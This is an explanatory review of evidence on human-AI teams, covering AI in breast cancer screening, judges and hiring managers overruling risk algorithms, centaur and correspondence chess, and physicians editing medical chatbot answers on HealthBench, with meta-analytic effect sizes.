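The safety net is easier to interpret because the software recorded what happened at each step. Radiologists in the AI group saw 2,233 warnings and changed their minds after 1,077 of them. Those changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women screened, which is most of the adjusted difference in detection. The radiologists rejected the other 1,156. Nobody yet knows how many of those rejections were right, because the women did not have the tests needed to tell. Eisemann and colleagues plan to check after two to three years of follow-up.

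### What AI would have done alone

Sossavi and colleagues found only four studies with an AI-alone result, and left those results out of their pooled estimates because no programme screens with AI alone. The most informative of the four is ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which two radiologists and an AI system all assessed the same 55,581 women, so the researchers could compare several combinations of readers.

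| Readers | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Women recalled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4.50 | 2.93 |
| AI alone | 4.43 | 1.55 |
| AI and one radiologist | 4.70 | 2.80 |
| AI and two radiologists | 4.84 | 3.10 |

The AI alone found almost as many cancers as two radiologists, with about half the recalls. Adding one radiologist to the AI raised detection by 0.27 per 1,000 women and recalls by 12.5 per 1,000, or about 46 extra recalls for each extra cancer. By detection rate, the radiologist added value and the team showed synergy. Whether the radiologist was worth adding depends on how one weighs a missed cancer against dozens of unnecessary recalls.

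ScreenTrustCAD did not test AI entirely on its own, however. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) explains that mammograms the AI scored above a set threshold went to the consensus conference. Radiologists there may have dismissed some of the AI's false alarms, which would make its recall rate look lower than it would be without their review.

In other comparisons, the AI's rank depends on which cancers the researchers counted. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) tested an earlier Vara system on mammograms from two German sites that had not contributed to its training. The AI alone caught 84.6% of the cancers and cleared 91.3% of the healthy women. The average single radiologist did better on both, with 87.2% and 93.4%. But the dataset contained only cancers that double reading had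 found, so the comparison could not count in the AI's favor any cancer that both radiologists had missed.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) removes that handicap. The researchers ran Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) and followed the women for 39 months, so their count included cancers that screening had missed. The AI flagged 54.1% of all the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist, but the radiologist correctly cleared slightly more of the healthy women (95.2% compared with 94.3%). The AI flagged a quarter of the interval cancers. That figure may overstate how many it would have helped to detect, because nobody recalled those women at the time, and further tests might not have found a cancer that was still very small.

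Researchers who simulated 11 screening arrangements using 122,969 examinations told the European Society of Radiology that recalling women on the AI's score alone "is not a reasonable set-up". Several combinations of AI and radiologists did much better in the simulations. They halved the number of readings and detected cancer in 0.59% to 0.60% of examinations, compared with 0.61% for double reading.

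### Decision referral

Leibig and colleagues also simulated a way of dividing the work, which they call decision referral. It uses two thresholds on the AI's score:

1. If the score is below the lower threshold, the AI classifies the mammogram as normal.
2. If the score is above the upper threshold, the AI classifies it as suspicious.
3. If the score is in between, a radiologist decides without seeing the AI's opinion.

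This arrangement caught 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers than the radiologist alone and correctly cleared 1.0 point more of the healthy women. It achieved synergy by outperforming both the radiologist and the AI on both measures, even though the AI was weaker than the radiologist overall. It worked because the AI was more accurate when it was confident, with an AUC of 0.982 on the mammograms it decided itself, compared with 0.951 on all the mammograms.

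The simulation assumed that people would accept every confident AI decision and read the remaining mammograms as before. In PRAIM, radiologists rejected just over half of the safety net's warnings, so a real programme that leaves the final decision to people may not match the simulated gain. The comparison was also with one radiologist, whereas German programmes use two. Fisches and colleagues later simulated whole programmes in *Strategies for integrating artificial intelligence into mammography screening programmes*, using nearly 1.9 million examinations from Germany, the UK and Sweden. According to Sossavi and colleagues, decision referral raised detection by 8.3% and reduced workload by 84%, a better result than either using AI alone or only clearing the lowest-risk mammograms.

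### Why dividing the work may succeed

The chest X-ray radiologists had to combine the AI's probability with their own opinion, and they did this badly. Triage avoids that step because the score determines who reads the mammogram, so nobody has to decide how much weight to give it. The safety net does prompt the radiologist to make a second judgement, but only after she has formed her own, and in PRAIM it did so in fewer than 1% of examinations.

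Cancer is also rare, so most recalls that override a normal label are false alarms. Radiologists in PRAIM's AI group read 154,891 mammograms that the AI had labelled normal and recalled 1,905 of the women, 20 of whom had cancer. In the override formula, that is 20 corrective overrides and 1,885 harmful ones, or 94 false alarms for every cancer, compared with about six across all recalls in the AI group. Human judgement added least on these mammograms, though the 20 diagnoses may still justify the false alarms because a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary recall.

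Neither large study compared dividing the work with joint reading, so neither shows that dividing it is better for mammograms. MASAI used both approaches, since radiologists saw the AI's marks on the more suspicious images. Sossavi and colleagues found two studies in which radiologists read with the AI's marks on display. The pooled estimate was a 31% increase in detection, with an interval from a 10% decrease to a 91% increase. Joint reading may work better for mammograms than it did for chest X-rays, or the AI may just be better at mammograms.

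Delegation also helps less if people struggle with the same cases as the AI. In a Dutch simulation, the AI made the decision on mammograms it was certain about, and radiologists read the rest. This reduced radiologists' workload by 38% but left recall and detection about the same as with standard reading, according to Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025). Sarah Verboom, who led the study, says in Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that radiologists also made more mistakes on the mammograms the AI was uncertain about.

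### Letting AI clear mammograms that nobody reads

Eisemann and colleagues used PRAIM's records to estimate what would happen if radiologists never read the mammograms that the AI labelled normal. Detection would be 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with the 17.6% increase PRAIM observed, and recalls would be 15.0% lower, compared with the observed 2.5% decrease. They did this analysis after seeing the data, and it counts only cancers that screening found. The AI had labelled 45 of the 2,881 cancers (1.6%) as normal.

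The true number of misses could be higher. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms with a normal label, nearly twice the rate in the AI group. The label may have made radiologists in the AI group less careful, since they spent a median of 16 seconds on these mammograms and 30 seconds on those without a label. Or they may have moved doubtful cases to their usual software, but the counts are too small to tell.

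A team in Córdoba, Spain, has since tested this kind of workflow prospectively and published the results in March 2026. The AI cleared low-risk mammograms, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. According to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, radiologists read only about a third of the examinations. Detection rose by 15% compared with standard double reading, but recalls also rose by nearly 15%, rather than falling as PRAIM's calculation had predicted. The extra recalls must have come from the mammograms that radiologists read, because a mammogram cleared by the AI can't lead to a recall.

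Cancer is more common in those remaining mammograms than in ordinary screening. In PRAIM's AI group, it was present in about 16 of every 1,000 mammograms without a normal label, compared with about 6 of every 1,000 overall. Mammograms without the label also took longer to read, an average of 67 seconds compared with 39 for those with it. Letting AI clear the 59% labelled normal would therefore have saved only about 46% of the reading time. PRAIM's calculation assumed that radiologists would read the harder cases just as well without easy ones in between. Radiologists would still run the consensus conferences and carry out the follow-up tests and biopsies.

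Screening programmes would also need women to accept the change. Verboom told Healthcare in Europe that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. In her simulation, the AI alone would have made 19% of the recall decisions. She suggests that women may find the use of AI more acceptable if radiologists review the uncertain cases. According to ScienceBlog, several programmes in Sweden and Denmark already use AI, largely because they are short of staff.

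Someone also has to check that the thresholds still work. When researchers installed Google's system at 12 NHS sites, without letting it affect patients' care, its scores were distributed differently from those in the older data, so they had to recalibrate the threshold. Radiologists who read every mammogram may notice that the AI is clearing cancers, but if nobody reads the cleared ones, the mistake may not become apparent until interval cancers appear months or years later.

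## Judges and hiring managers who can overrule an algorithm

When a judge overrules an algorithm and keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back to court, so studies of real decisions have to estimate part of what the algorithm would have achieved alone. In one American city, economists estimate that 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm they were free to overrule. At 15 firms, managers who more often went against a job test hired people who left sooner. But in a randomised trial in Wisconsin, the algorithm alone did worse than the judge.

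### Bail decisions in one city

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. By law, the judges had to release most defendants while minimising misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended. An algorithm added up points for facts such as previous arrests and recommended detaining the riskiest defendants, about 16% of the total.

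Judges saw a report containing the risk scores, the recommendation and information that the algorithm did not use, such as details of the charge, whether the defendant was homeless and any signs of mental illness. They generally decided from this report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. They overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

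Judges sometimes override an algorithm only because they are more lenient or stricter than the people who designed it. To account for this, the economists compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of her defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Because the number released is the same, any difference in misconduct must come from which defendants she released.

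### The missing outcomes

This comparison is difficult because past decisions determine which outcomes researchers can see, which is known as the selective labels problem. Suppose a judge and an algorithm would each release 80 of the same 100 defendants, and 70 people are on both lists. Researchers can see how all 80 of the judge's choices behaved, but only 70 of the algorithm's, because the judge kept the other ten in jail. Leaving those ten out would bias the comparison if they differed from the rest, and the judge presumably had some reason for detaining them. When Angelova and colleagues instead assumed the best and then the worst about such defendants, they could only place the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm between 0% and 98%.

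They got a far more precise answer from the way the court assigned cases. Judges worked in rotating shifts, so it was close to random which judge a defendant got at a given time. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of people, but some released many more of them than others. The estimate takes three steps:

1. Take all defendants with risk scores below some cutoff. For each judge, plot the misconduct rate of those she released against the share she released. Extending the trend to a release rate of 100% gives the misconduct rate to expect if everyone below the cutoff had gone free.
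2. Repeat this for many cutoffs, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate the judges used.
3. Compare each judge's misconduct rate with the algorithm's at her own release rate, allowing for chance variation in her cases.

The first step is fairly safe if some judges release nearly everyone below the cutoff, because the economists then don't have to extend the trend far. At the lower cutoffs, at least one judge usually released everyone. When the economists extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

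The method can't be used for people whom no judge could release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives the example of offenders who are ineligible for bail. Angelova and colleagues left out 2,144 cases in which a separate legal hold would have kept the defendant in jail whatever the judge decided. Even with such cases excluded, *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that some uncertainty is unavoidable, because every way of filling in the missing outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify.

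### How badly the judges did

At the judges' existing release rates, overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points (standard error 0.5), or about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm (standard error 6.1 points), and a more sophisticated machine-learning model would have beaten 95% of them. Angelova and colleagues kept the 90% estimate in the version later published in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

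They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. This is the study's most startling claim but also one of its least certain, because the standard error is 14.1 points and the true share could plausibly be below half. The claim also depends on a small difference between two averages. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among released defendants, and the economists estimate that it would have been 14.7% if everyone had been released. Since 83% were released, these figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have misbehaved, so judges would have been jailing safer people than they released. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one point. If the true figure were 15.7%, about 15% of the detained defendants would have misbehaved, and the judges' choices would look about as good as chance.

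Every judge in the study could see the risk scores, so the results don't show whether the scores made the judges any better.

### The judges who beat the algorithm

The remaining 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm, which is synergy if they would also have done worse without it. The estimates were too noisy to identify these judges reliably, so Angelova and colleagues split the 62 judges into those who very probably did worse than the algorithm and everyone else. The stronger group's misconduct rate averaged 1.5 points below the algorithm's, and the weaker group's averaged 3.5 points above it. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, so these differences were not just luck.

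The two groups overruled the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. As with the radiologists who read chest X-rays, experience did not predict who did well. Neither did political affiliation or having a law degree. Former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group.

The stronger judges seem to have differed from the weaker ones in how they used private information. The economists trained a model to predict each group's decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The stronger judges did better than the model's imitation of them, so whatever else they considered was helping them find real exceptions, which Meehl called broken legs. The weaker judges did worse than the model's imitation of them, because most of the exceptions they saw were imaginary.

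Two further results fit this explanation. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when setting bail, while the weaker ones put more weight on race. The economists also studied how release rates changed after a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Such a case provided almost no information about the next defendants, but the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the following four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed.

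Better prediction may not fully explain the stronger judges' advantage. They were more likely to release people on conditions such as drug treatment or supervision, while the weaker judges relied more on money bail. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, some of the advantage came from changing how defendants behaved, and a court that followed the algorithm could impose the same conditions.

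### Managers who hire against a test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or answering calls. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred. The main outcome was how long new workers stayed. This mattered to the firms because new workers received several weeks of paid training, and half of those who left did so within 99 days.

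Introducing the test increased the time workers stayed by about 25%, which is augmentation. The economists then counted exceptions, in which a manager hired someone over an applicant with a better rating. They divided each manager's exceptions by the largest number possible with the same applicants and vacancies, because a manager with only green applicants can't make any. The average exception rate was 22%. Among managers at the same location, those with a rate one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time.

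Selective labels are a problem here too, since nobody knows how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. But managers sometimes passed over an applicant and hired them in a later month. Green applicants who were first passed over for a red one stayed about 14% longer than the red hire, and yellow applicants stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer than the yellow hire, but this estimate was too imprecise to rule out no difference. The comparison may also overstate the test's accuracy, because applicants who were eventually hired were probably stronger than those who never were.

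The records also don't include job offers. If every green applicant turns down an offer and the manager then hires a yellow one, she looks as if she overruled the test even though she followed it. Hoffman and colleagues got similar results when they looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this is less likely.

The study doesn't estimate how the test would have done alone. It shows that hires were worse under managers who overruled the test more often, but not that never overruling it would have been best. A manager who made only a few exceptions, for good reasons, might still have beaten the test.

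### A trial in which the algorithm did worse

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) reached a different result in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* They tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score based on age and criminal history, in Dane County, Wisconsin. In 1,891 cases, a judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. The judge saw the PSA's recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases.

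The researchers counted two kinds of error: imposing cash bail on someone who would have behaved without it, and giving a signature bond to someone who then misbehaved. Nobody can tell which defendants received needless cash bail, but random assignment lets the researchers measure how the recommendation changed its rate. Both halves should contain the same share of people who would behave on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to 2 percentage points more of these people after seeing the PSA, needless cash bail must have fallen by 2 points.

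Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rate. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the same trial, found tentative signs that the recommendation made decisions less harsh for women and stricter for men with high risk scores. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, introducing risk scores in real courts has so far had modest effects at most.

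The trial had no arm in which the PSA decided alone, so the researchers calculated the best and worst results it could have had. Only cases in which the judge and the PSA disagreed affect the comparison. In 195 of the 943 cases the judge decided without seeing the PSA, the PSA recommended cash bail but the judge gave a signature bond, so the outcome is known. In another 89, the judge imposed cash bail against the PSA's recommendation, so no one knows what would have happened on a signature bond. If 10% of the defendants in the 195 cases were arrested for a new violent crime, twice the average in the trial, the PSA would have been right about roughly 20 of them and wrong about 175. Even if it had been right about all 89 of the others, it would have made about 66 more errors than the judge.

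The researchers also calculated that the PSA alone made significantly more errors than the judge about missed court dates and new violent crimes, mainly because it would have imposed more needless cash bail. A large language model also did worse than the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues present the results as an illustration of their method, and the final figures may differ because the data are interim.

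The two bail studies don't necessarily conflict. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, which tests how well an algorithm ranks defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues scored the PSA's recommendations as issued, and the PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. When only 5% of defendants are arrested for a violent crime, a stricter rule will usually make more errors even if it ranks people well, so the PSA might have beaten the judge with a more lenient threshold. The main analysis also makes the PSA look worse by counting needless cash bail and a violent crime as equally bad. A court that considered the crime much worse might prefer the stricter rule.

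### When an override serves another aim

All of these comparisons assume that the person is pursuing the goal the algorithm was designed for. A judge who seems bad at predicting misconduct may be preventing violent crime while allowing more missed court dates, or trying to treat racial groups more equally.

Angelova and colleagues tested several of these possibilities. They got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent crimes. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to produce smaller racial disparities, so the less accurate judges don't seem to have been trading accuracy for fairness.

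Judges' desire to avoid blame is harder to rule out. If a judge releases someone who then commits a murder, everyone may hear about it, but nobody can prove that a person she detained would have behaved. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Recommendations can also protect judges who want to be lenient. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. One explanation Albright suggests is that judges are less liable for a mistake if they followed the algorithm's recommendation.

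If fear of blame explains some overrides, judges may be better at predicting misconduct than their decisions suggest, and training them to predict it better would not help much. But the law in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. By that standard, detaining a low-risk defendant to avoid criticism is a bad decision, even if the judge predicted the risk correctly.

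Hiring managers might likewise accept workers who leave sooner if they get more done. Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the workers, and found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people. Some managers may just have preferred applicants who shared their interests, which doesn't benefit the firm. The workers did not work in teams and the managers generally did not supervise them, so the exceptions were unlikely to have other benefits that the data would miss. Managers' judgement may be more useful in hiring for complex jobs.

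The objection is stronger when a decision has several legitimate aims. In sentencing, for example, judges may consider more than the risk of another crime, so a judge who departs from a risk score may have predicted the risk correctly but given more weight to something else.

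## How the human contribution changed as chess engines and medical chatbots improved

Most of the experiments described so far tested one version of an AI system, so they measure the value of human input at a single moment. Chess and a medical benchmark called HealthBench show how that value changed over successive generations of AI. In both, people improved on the results of earlier systems but added little or nothing measurable to those of later ones. There is much less evidence that people made the newest systems' results worse.

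### Amateurs with three computers

Garry Kasparov introduced Advanced Chess in 1998, a year after losing a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. Players choose their own moves but can consult a chess engine, a program that evaluates positions and suggests moves. Kasparov's first match, against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, ended 3–3. Both players had an engine, so the match could not show whether a person with an engine was better than an engine alone.

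Freestyle tournaments came closer to testing this, because engines could also enter alone. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, distinguishes freestyle teams, which can combine several engines and several people, from Advanced Chess players, who use engines to extend their own analysis.

About 50 teams played in the qualifier for the 2005 PAL/CSS freestyle tournament. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players using computers, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005). Two versions of the Hydra supercomputer had already been eliminated. The only quarter-finalist playing without human help, Dieb Fritz, lost to a grandmaster who had a weaker machine. On move 17, Dieb Fritz advanced a pawn, trapping its bishop behind its own pawns, and the trapped bishop decided the endgame more than 20 moves later.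 The commentator thought only a person could have planned for that endgame so early.

Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the 2005 freestyle chess tournament using three computers and four engines. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398, about 1,000 points below some of the grandmasters in the event. They won the final by only one game, but they had finished a full point ahead of everyone else in both the qualifier and the main event, so luck is unlikely to explain their win.

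The economist Tyler Cowen suggests how such weak players could have helped. In Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), he says that the person's job was usually to choose between engines that gave conflicting advice, not to contribute chess judgement. When engines disagree, at least one of them may be wrong, and a person needs that kind of warning to override them selectively. Cowen adds that programs now make this choice too. Researchers have built a system that combines up to ten versions of an AI player and plays better than AlphaZero, the program they started from.

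The human advantage was already smaller at the second PAL/CSS tournament. A team running Hydra won, as Nickel reports in *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. Vasik Rajlich came second playing with his own engine, Rybka, and Rybka alone came third. The organisers then planned to give each player 60 minutes instead of 45, and more extra time per move, so that people could play "a more constructive role".

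Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) say in *Modeling the Centaur* that a human-engine team (a "centaur") consistently won the eight tournaments held between 2005 and 2008. This is the best evidence of synergy in chess, although it is unclear how much the people running Hydra added to its moves.

### Did engines alone overtake the teams by 2017?

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) repeats a common claim that by 2017 AI alone had surpassed even the best human-AI chess teams. Two events from that year offer little support for the claim, since one involved no such teams and the other is weak evidence.

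In late 2017, AlphaZero taught itself chess and beat a world-champion program, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) describe in *AlphaZero*. This shows how fast engines were improving, but AlphaZero played another engine, not a person working with one.

The other event was the Ultimate Challenge, an online freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes. An engine called Zor came first, and the best centaur came third. But 89% of games ended in draws, and accidents decided many of the rest. In the forum thread *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, Ozymandias describes forfeits, lost connections and blunders that were mostly mouse slips. He quotes the organisers as saying that Zor would probably stay ahead on a tie-break if another player matched its score. Mouse slips are a real drawback of having a person enter the moves, but they aren't evidence about that person's judgement.

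With so many draws, even a long tournament can't reliably identify the best player. If 89% of games are drawn, a player who would score 51% in the long run needs about 1,100 games before that result is clearly different from 50%. Over 30 games, chance could move a score by 6 percentage points in either direction.

Earlier results don't settle the question either. A team led by Anson Williams won the 2014 Freestyle Battle, a two-month event with 30 entrants (Nickel, 2014, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*). But entrants could choose each round whether to play as a centaur or let an engine play alone, so the final standings don't separate the two. Molina (2014), in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, complains that reports on the event overlooked the influence of blunders and missed games. The server that hosted these tournaments published ratings for centaurs, but the later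 of its two lists stops in 2014.

Kasparov said in 2017 that a centaur with the right operator could still beat the best engines. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Gwern about centaurs*, the writer Gwern estimates that the centaur era lasted "barely a decade" and would have been shorter if the tournaments had continued. Engines may well have overtaken the teams by 2017, but nobody seems to have played enough games to show it. The results fit equally well with teams and engines having become too close in strength to tell apart.

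### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess gives people much more time to contribute. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, and players in the 32nd world championship final, which began in 2020, had 50 days for every ten moves. CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, lists the results of every world final since 1950.

| Final | Years | Games drawn (%) |
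|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 25.9 |
| 5th | 1965–1968 | 37.1 |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 43.3 |
| 15th | 1996–2002 | 35.8 |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 67.6 |
| 25th | 2009–2013 | 75.0 |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93.4 |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 87.5 |

Even the last figure understates how rarely anyone wins, because one player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games, according to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*. Without his games, 116 of the other 120 were draws, or about 97%. Williamson (2023), in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, quotes a count of 55 draws and no wins at that point in the next final.

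The American Jon Edwards became the 32nd world correspondence chess champion on a tie-break, with two wins and 14 draws. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), he shows how, a few years earlier, a person could still beat the engines. In one game, the engines favoured castling, which led to an endgame with an extra pawn, but his opponent could have blocked the pawn permanently for a draw. Edwards instead found a rook move that led to a winning endgame. He knew when to overrule the engines because he knew what kind of position they misjudged.

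Engines that evaluate positions with neural networks appeared shortly before he wrote and removed most of these opportunities. In the world final, Edwards tried a four-step plan against Sergey Osipov that depended on forcing Osipov to advance one pawn. It took 37 moves to get the pawn halfway. The rest would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50 such moves. Edwards changed plans, and the game was drawn on move 119.

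In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (Edwards, 2023), Edwards credits himself with the plans in his recent games, which he says were "human inspired and directed" and only checked by computers. That may be true, but one of his two wins in the final came from a clerical error. Compared with the 8 points he would have earned by drawing all 16 games, his chess ideas added at most half a point. Hans Berliner, by contrast, won the fifth championship in 1968 with 12 more wins than losses.

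Correspondence chess has no AI-alone group for comparison, so the draw rate doesn't directly measure how much human input adds. It does limit how much these players can be adding, because if some of them could reliably improve on an engine, they should sometimes beat those who merely copy its moves. But draws also hide improvement, because once both sides play almost perfectly, neither a better player nor a better engine can win many more games. The ICCF has since tried a tournament in which players must start from set openings, according to Uski's forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws*.

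### Why a weaker partner stops helping

Shoresh and Loewenstein avoided the problem of draws by simulating teams of players who were far from perfect. They paired Maia, a program trained to imitate a strong amateur, with Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself. When the two disagreed, a third program called the manager chose which of their moves to play. Each team played 1,000 games against another engine and scored one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

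When the partners were about equally strong, Maia alone earned 40% of the points, Leela alone 35%, and the team 54%. The team's manager had learned which partner to follow in which positions, without seeing the moves they suggested. With a very strong chess engine as manager, the team earned only about 50%, possibly because the engine evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself.

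The researchers then replaced Leela with three successively stronger versions and made the opponent stronger too. Both kinds of manager still achieved synergy with the first version, but neither did with the other two. An idealised manager, which could simulate how both partners and the opponent would continue, still achieved considerable synergy in the most unequal teams. Maia's moves were therefore sometimes better than Leela's, but the realistic managers could not identify when.

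Maia is a poor substitute for someone like Edwards, who can spend days on a move, and neither partner in the simulation looked ahead before choosing. The simulation still shows that a weaker partner can have something to contribute long after people have stopped being able to use it.

### Physicians editing chatbot answers

In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations that it created with 262 doctors from 60 countries. Each conversation ends with a message that needs an answer. Answers are scored on accuracy, completeness, communication, understanding of context and whether they follow instructions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. An answer's score is roughly the share of available points it earns. For a question about chest pain, for example, a rubric might give points for advising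 the person to call an ambulance and for asking about other symptoms.

OpenAI had some physicians write answers unaided and others start from its models' answers. The second group improved the answers of the September 2024 models. By April 2025 that benefit had disappeared, and unedited answers from the newer models, o3 and GPT-4.1, scored higher than the physicians' answers. Unaided physicians scored lowest. National Law Review's *HealthBench* (2025) also reports that physicians could improve older models' answers but wrote weaker answers than the best models when working alone.

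The models improved a great deal between the two tests. On the full benchmark, o3 scored 0.60, compared with 0.32 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The physicians' contribution, measured as T − A, fell from positive to about zero in seven months. This drop is not evidence that their edits made the newer answers worse.

OpenAI acknowledges that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers to medical questions. As in the GPT-4 diagnosis trial, physicians who write less may lose points for what they leave out. The low score of unaided physicians is therefore hard to interpret. The scores of physicians who edited a model's answer have less of this problem, because the draft was already in a form that scores well on the rubric. But a physician who cut a long draft down to what a patient needed could have made it more useful and still lowered its score.

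The form of the answers also can't easily explain the change over time, since the physicians were graded on the same kind of rubric in both rounds. Newer models may have been better at covering everything a rubric might include, leaving physicians fewer omissions to fix. The decline in the physicians' contribution would then be real but would partly reflect the models' thoroughness rather than their medical judgement.

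GPT-4.1 scored the answers, although it was also one of the models being tested. OpenAI found that its scores agreed with doctors' scores about as well as doctors agree with each other. This supports the scores in general, but a small bias toward answers like GPT-4.1's own could still affect the comparison when the edited and unedited versions are close.

### Tests with 2026 models

Nobody appears to have repeated the editing experiment with a 2026 model. OpenAI's newer benchmark, HealthBench Professional, covers consultations, medical writing and research. GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0, while physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Doctors had designed about a third of the examples to expose the models' weaknesses, which should have put the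 AI at a disadvantage. But the physicians wrote their answers without AI, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), so the benchmark did not test human-AI teams.

The lead over physicians also depends on the system. Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional* lists GPT-5.4 at 48.1 outside ChatGPT for Clinicians, so about 11 points of the 15-point lead came from the product built around the model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8, almost the same as the physicians.

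OpenAI has also reported that physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant above those written by other physicians. The newsletter AI-Rx objects that such ratings probably measure how well an answer communicates, not clinical reasoning. This comparison did not include a human-AI team either.

### Where the two cases differ

In both cases, people helped while the AI had weaknesses they could recognise. Edwards knew which endgames the engines misjudged, and physicians could presumably see what the older chatbots had left out. As the systems improved, they made fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones were harder for a person to find.

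The decline in the human contribution is easier to establish in chess than in medicine, because chess has fixed rules, both players see the whole board, and nobody disputes the result of a game. In HealthBench, the physician and the model also see the same information, which is only the written conversation, but the scoring is open to dispute. At a real appointment, information that only the doctor has could remain valuable even if editing a chatbot's written answers no longer helps.

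Medical chatbots' answers also leave much more room for improvement than chess engines' moves. A correspondence player can improve almost nothing in a modern engine's play, but o3 missed about 40% of the points on HealthBench. Some of those points may have been unreasonable or impossible to earn. If most were reasonable and achievable, physicians still had plenty to add to the newer models' answers but failed to find it.

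## What the meta-analyses find across hundreds of experiments

Individual experiments can mislead because people arguing for or against human review can cite the ones that suit them. In a meta-analysis, researchers set the inclusion rules first and then pool every study that qualifies. Vaccaro and colleagues did this for 106 experiments in 2024 and found that human-AI teams scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the human or the AI alone. In October 2026, the same three researchers released a second meta-analysis, limited to generative AI, which found the same pattern. Results varied enormously around both averages, and many teams did outperform both the human and the AI alone.

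### What an effect size means

Some experiments measure the percentage of correct answers and others rate quality on a seven-point scale. To pool them, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. Many experiments tested several kinds of team or several outcomes, so the 106 experiments produced 370 effect sizes.

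If people's scores on a test had a standard deviation of 10 points, the average human-AI team would score 6.4 points higher than the average person working alone (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 7.4) and 2.3 points lower than the better partner working alone (interval 0.7 to 3.9). If scores also followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen team would outscore a randomly chosen person about 67% of the time and the better partner about 44% of the time. By convention, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

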